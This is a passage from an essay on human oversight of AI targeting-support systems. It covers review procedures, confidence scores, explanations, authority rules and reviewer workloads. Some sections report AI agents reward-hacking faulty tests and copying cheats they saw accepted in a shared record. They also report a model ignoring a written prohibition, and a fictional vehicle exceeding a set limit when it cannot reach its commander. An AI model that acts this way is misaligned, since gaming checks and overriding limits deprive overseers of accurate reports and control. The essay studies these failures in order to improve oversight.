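The one-point loss with good advice could easily be due to chance. If it is real, judging first still raises average accuracy unless the advice is right more than about 94 per cent of the time. Yan did not test the method under time pressure, but the errors were designed to be plausible, so the experiment resembles enemy deception more closely than most do.

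To use this method, a platform like Maven would have to show the analyst the image without its yellow box and ask what is there. That could work for identifying an object the software has already picked out, but not for searching, because people cannot look at every image.

A stricter design never shows the reviewer the AI's answer. A person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested this procedure by reconstructing it from ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements on matters such as skin cancer and faked videos. The procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than letting people see the AI's advice and decide. Between 22 and 49 per cent of cases needed the second person, depending on the dataset.

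The gain came from cases where the AI was right, in which separate judgements were 10.4 points more accurate than judgements made with advice. Where the AI was wrong, they were 11.9 points less accurate, because people and AI tended to make mistakes on the same cases. The AI was right 77 per cent of the time in these datasets. If the gains and losses stayed the same, the advantage would disappear once the AI's accuracy fell below about 53 per cent. A skilled opponent might cause such a drop with a new decoy. If the decoy fooled both the person and the AI, they would agree and the case would not be checked again.

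### Confidence, data age and disagreement

Showing people how confident an AI is does not always improve their decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted high-confidence advice more often than low-confidence advice, yet made no better decisions. They also struggled with the cases the AI was unsure about, so a low score gave them a reason to doubt its advice but didn't help them find a better answer.

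People can learn how far to trust an AI system's confidence scores. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants used only a system's stated confidence to predict whether its answers were right. With practice, they learned to correct for scores that were too high or too low, and even for a system that was less accurate when it was more confident. People need accurate feedback to learn this, and a successful decoy can distort that feedback.

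Commanders at Minab reportedly approved the strikes despite warnings about the age of the data, so showing its age was not enough. A stronger design would require an action, for example by holding a planned target until someone has compared its newest image with the one its database entry was based on.

A reviewer can investigate a disagreement between sources more easily than a low overall score, such as "71 per cent confident", because the disagreement suggests what to check next. For example, radar may show a boat where the camera does not. Central Command has since added a feature of this kind to Maven.

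### Explanations

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested explanations with a single combined recommendation and with advice split by source. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0 per cent of the time without an explanation and 37.7 per cent with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations improved appropriate reliance overall by 2.1 percentage points with combined advice and 3.8 with split advice, but only because people followed more of the correct advice.

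Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8 per cent of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after also reading its explanation, while their average confidence rose. Marusich and colleagues found that persuasive explanations made decision times more variable, which makes it harder for a headquarters to keep to a planned four minutes per target.

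Explanations seem more useful when they point to evidence the reader can check. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12 per cent. A reviewer of the Minab site would have learned very little from "naval facility, high confidence", but would have had a reason to look further if the explanation had been "naval facility, according to an entry older than the fence in the 2016 image".

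### Making it easier to refuse

Reviewers who have the authority to refuse may rarely use it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment with about 840 people in which AI advice reduced the share of "I don't know" answers by about 30 percentage points. Raising the stakes did not significantly change that effect. The advice also lowered accuracy by as much as 17 points.

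A screen that offers only "approve" and "reject" forces an unsure officer to choose one. A third button, "not enough evidence", could put the target on hold until someone finds more. The button would be easy to add, but it needs to be tested under pressure, because officers could still be reluctant to press it when their commander wants the list finished.

### Practice with a system that fails

The National Academies recommend training people and AI together in simulations that include unusual cases and unexpected events, but say that finding effective methods will take considerable research. The best support for such training so far is indirect. Besides the experiment on confidence scores, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which people's acceptance of an AI's advice depended more on the accuracy they observed than on the AI's stated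 confidence. An officer may therefore learn more from watching a detector mistake a bus for a launcher than from reading its error rate.

Trainers have to decide how often the system should fail in exercises. If it fails in a third of exercises but in only one of every 200 real cases, new operators may begin by distrusting it and then stop checking after a few weeks without a failure. One remedy is to plant occasional false targets in the live queue, as airport security systems add images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. This would keep reviewers in practice and directly measure the share of false alerts they accept. The platform would need a reliable way to remove each planted target before anyone could attack it.

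### Setting authority in advance

When there is no time to review each case, commanders can decide beforehand where, when and against what a system may act. The US Navy's Close-in Weapons System, a rapid-firing gun that defends ships at short range, can fire by itself. According to CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making*, crews enable that setting only under strict conditions and with a well-known protocol. Probasco and colleagues want similar rules for decision-support systems. Commanders would permit their use depending on time, place and context, and withdraw permission when conditions change.

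The Navy's experience shows that such rules are workable, but no public comparison exists of error rates with and without them. The rules can also fail, as they did with the Patriot missile system, whose largely automatic operation did not suit the conditions of 2003.

Headquarters can also relax their own rules. Probasco and colleagues cite reports that Israel's use of Lavender and the Gospel involved extensive oversight before October 2023 and much less afterwards. One source said, "we put everything into automated systems". The Israeli military disputes such accounts.

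### Shifting authority as the pace changes

Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, proposes shifting authority between people and machines during an operation, depending on tempo, uncertainty and the risk of escalation. Besides in-the-loop and on-the-loop control, Annett describes a "near-the-loop" arrangement, in which people keep influencing the machine's aims and thresholds, but reports no test of the proposal.

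A related idea exists as a computer simulation. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, modelled an hour of planning for a cyber attack on the air defences of a coastal city. The AI's authority changed according to this rule, with every quantity on the right measured from 0 to 1:

change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

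In the simulation, trust began at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35. These values gave a change of +0.18, so the AI's authority grew. For about half an hour, the team kept an acceptable balance between military advantage and harm to civilians. Trust then collapsed, the AI quickly lost its authority, and the team no longer kept that balance. No people took part and the researchers chose the weights, so the result describes their equations and is weak evidence about real officers.

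A sudden wave of decoys would raise the tempo, which is a reason to give the machine more authority, but it would also raise uncertainty, which is a reason to give it less. If the rule for setting the machine's authority gives priority to tempo, an enemy can reduce human supervision by sending more decoys. Giving priority to uncertainty instead returns work to people when they are busiest.

### Setting intent and limits

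Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose that people stop approving actions one at a time. They build on mission command, a military practice in which commanders state the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and let subordinates decide how to carry out the task. Machines would receive the same kind of order. People could then spend their time on a few careful decisions, and the system would keep working when jamming makes constant supervision impossible.

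The paper illustrates the idea with a fictional evacuation. A driverless vehicle must take a wounded soldier to a field hospital, and the commander chooses one of three routes. The vehicle must report back if its risk of detection rises above normal limits or if a detour adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, which fails to get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves afterwards, and Hepworth and colleagues count this as a success because it served the mission's purpose.

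That is probably the right choice for an ambulance. For an armed vehicle it would be alarming, because the machine exceeded a limit when it could not contact anyone, and in a war with heavy jamming that could happen every day. An order to an armed machine would have to specify which limits it may weigh against its purpose and which must make it stop.

Nobody has tested the proposal with a real unit. In the British experiments, Claude Mythos 5 sometimes ignored a written prohibition, so an armed machine would also need physical limits, such as a lock that prevents firing outside a marked area.

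### Using a second AI as checker

A second AI system could check every recommendation without getting tired. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows both the promise and a danger of this kind of checking. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The agents were told not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to report any task they could not complete. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke that first rule to pass the faulty test.

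When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94 per cent cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected work stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it cheated too. The reviewer and these agents were the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so a model can evidently recognise a cheat as a reviewer and still copy one when doing the work itself.

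Early warnings worked much better than late ones. After an honest agent warned the team, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record showed no verdict on the cheat, compared with 82 per cent if it showed the cheat as accepted. Adding a line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Models differed widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat.

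Shortcuts might spread in the same way among agents that prepare targets. If one agent marks a site as verified without opening the image and the system accepts this, other agents could copy it. This is a conjecture, because Vaid tested only programming. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, but did not establish whether removing rejected attempts to cheat from the record would stop the copying.

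The evidence of cheating was in the code that Vaid's reviewer read, but the data a target checker receives may not show that a building is a school. Two models trained on similar pictures are likely to have difficulty identifying the same vehicles, and models that read the same database can repeat the same wrong label even if different companies built them.

Testers should measure a checker on the false targets that fooled the first system, because it may do much worse on those than on false targets in general.

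Human checkers have the same problem to some extent. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47 per cent of the time when that answer was wrong and the first person had disagreed with it. Giving a checker different evidence may help more than using a different model. A simple program that compared the target list with a public map might have caught the Minab error, while a powerful model given only the old database entry would have had little evidence of it.

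### What the organisation has to do

Good screens and procedures can decay as software, staff and opponents change. CSET recommends five measures to prevent this:

1. Commanders set criteria for when, where and in what context a unit may use the system.
2. Operators train on its abilities and limits, and those involved in lethal operations pass an examination suited to their role.
3. Units certify repeatedly that they can use the system properly, and share performance data with specialists.
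4. Each unit has a responsible AI officer, who passes on new information and reports incidents, much as safety officers already do for weapons.
5. That officer records the system's flaws and its users' mistakes.

Probasco and colleagues add that armed forces should consider publishing some incident reports so that other forces and civilian users can avoid the same errors. Britain already has responsible AI senior officers, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes their work. CSET's proposal would put such an officer in individual military units, closer to the people who see the mistakes.

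The main argument for these measures is that they resemble existing safety programmes. No published trial compares units with and without them. An army could run such a trial by introducing the measures in some units six months before others and planting the same false targets in both groups' exercises.

As with the analyst's note about Minab, a record helps the next reviewer only if it appears when they open the relevant case.

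### Sixty recommendations an hour

Suppose a cell receives 60 recommendations an hour and has four reviewers. Together they have 240 minutes an hour for review, or four minutes per recommendation. If they review only the riskiest quarter, they can spend 16 minutes on each of those 15, but the other 45 go unreviewed.

The following figures are invented. Of the 60 recommendations, 12 are wrong. Reviewers catch half of the wrong ones they see if they spend four minutes on each recommendation, and 90 per cent if they spend 16 minutes. They never reject a right one. A good risk ranking puts eight of the 12 errors in the quarter it rates riskiest, while a ranking no better than chance puts three there.

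| Policy | Wrong ones approved, good ranking | Wrong ones approved, chance ranking | Right ones dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 60 for four minutes each | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Review the riskiest 15, approve the rest unseen | 4.8 | 9.3 | 0 |
| Review the riskiest 15, drop the rest | 0.8 | 0.3 | 41 with a good ranking, 36 with a chance one |

If the cell approves the rest unseen, concentrating on the riskiest quarter beats reviewing everything only when

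share of errors in that quarter × catch rate at 16 minutes > catch rate at four minutes

With these figures, the riskiest quarter must contain at least seven of the 12 errors. If extra time helped only as much as it did in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, where the catch rate rose from 48 to 67 per cent, the minimum would be nine.

That paper also proves that a team with a fixed amount of time should spend most of it on the cases where the AI is least confident, as long as extra time improves decisions on those cases and not on the others. An enemy can exploit this by using decoys that the software labels confidently. If all 12 false targets were among the cases that nobody reviews, the team would catch none of them.

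If the recommendations are for strikes, approving 45 an hour without review would be hard to reconcile with the legal duty to verify targets. Approving them without review is easier to defend if they only move a sensor, because staff can undo the move. Postponing them is safer than approving them, but the backlog would grow by 45 an hour and reach 360 by the end of an eight-hour shift.

The reviewers could test whether the ranking works with a small random check. They could spend 14 minutes on each of the riskiest 15 and use the remaining half hour to check two of the other 45, chosen at random. If they still caught 90 per cent of the errors in what they reviewed, they would find one or two errors through these random checks in ten hours with the good ranking, and three or four with the chance ranking. After several days, they could tell fairly reliably which ranking they had, unless the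 enemy changed its methods during that time.

### Whether "team" is the right word

The National Academies favour treating AI as part of a team, because team members can share out work as demand changes and make up for each other's weaknesses. But Quandt (2023), reviewing their report, objects that it has no theory of what a team requires beyond interaction between people and AI. In Quandt's view, a person who sits at a workstation and follows instructions, unaware of any shared goal, is not part of a team. By that standard, software that draws boxes around tanks would not seem to be part of a team either.

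The word may also encourage misplaced trust. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that always stays near the platoon sergeant. Soldiers might think it was attached to the sergeant, when in fact a programming quirk made it favour familiar signals. They accept that mutual trust cannot apply to machines, though a commander can have confidence in how a machine behaves. Probasco and colleagues worry about products presented as an all-purpose "battle buddy", because users who think of software as a companion may give it tasks it has not been tested on.

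A more serious objection is that the word "team" blurs responsibility. Someone who reads that "the team decided" on a strike can't tell who approved it. Hepworth and colleagues insist that people remain accountable, but they also want to secure accountability at the level of the military unit, which could make it harder to identify one responsible person.

These are good reasons to call the software a tool in manuals and orders, but they do not weaken the case for testing people and software together. A force can measure how well they perform together and still name the officer who is responsible for each approval.

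### When people make a good system worse

Adding people can reduce accuracy. *Putting a human in the loop* found that participants were 7 percentage points more likely to choose an algorithm's help if they could adjust its recommendation. They also felt more confident in the predictions they submitted, but accuracy fell. An organisation that judged the arrangement by how much its staff liked it would have wrongly concluded that it worked.

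The separate-judgement method from Berger and colleagues shows how good people have to be. If each person is right with probability *h*, the machine is right with probability *m*, and their mistakes are independent, then

accuracy = *hm* + *h*²(1 − *m*) + *h*(1 − *h*)*m*

The first term covers cases in which the first person and the AI are both right. The other two terms cover disagreements that the second person settles correctly. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, the people must be right more than 75 per cent of the time for the combination to do better than the AI alone. In one of the datasets, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was 87 per cent accurate and people were 51 per cent accurate. The formula gives about 70 per cent for the combination, so using the AI alone would have been much better.

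An opponent changes this calculation because it can make the machine less accurate than it was in the last test. Suppose a new decoy cuts the machine's accuracy from 90 to 60 per cent while the people stay at 75. The combination is then right about 79 per cent of the time. The people now add almost 19 percentage points, where they added nothing before, provided the decoy does not fool them as well.

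Human review of a machine's decisions helps least when people have only the machine's data and a few seconds to respond, as with a fast radar track. In those cases people can probably do more good beforehand, by deciding when the machine may fire and making sure it has the positions of friendly aircraft.
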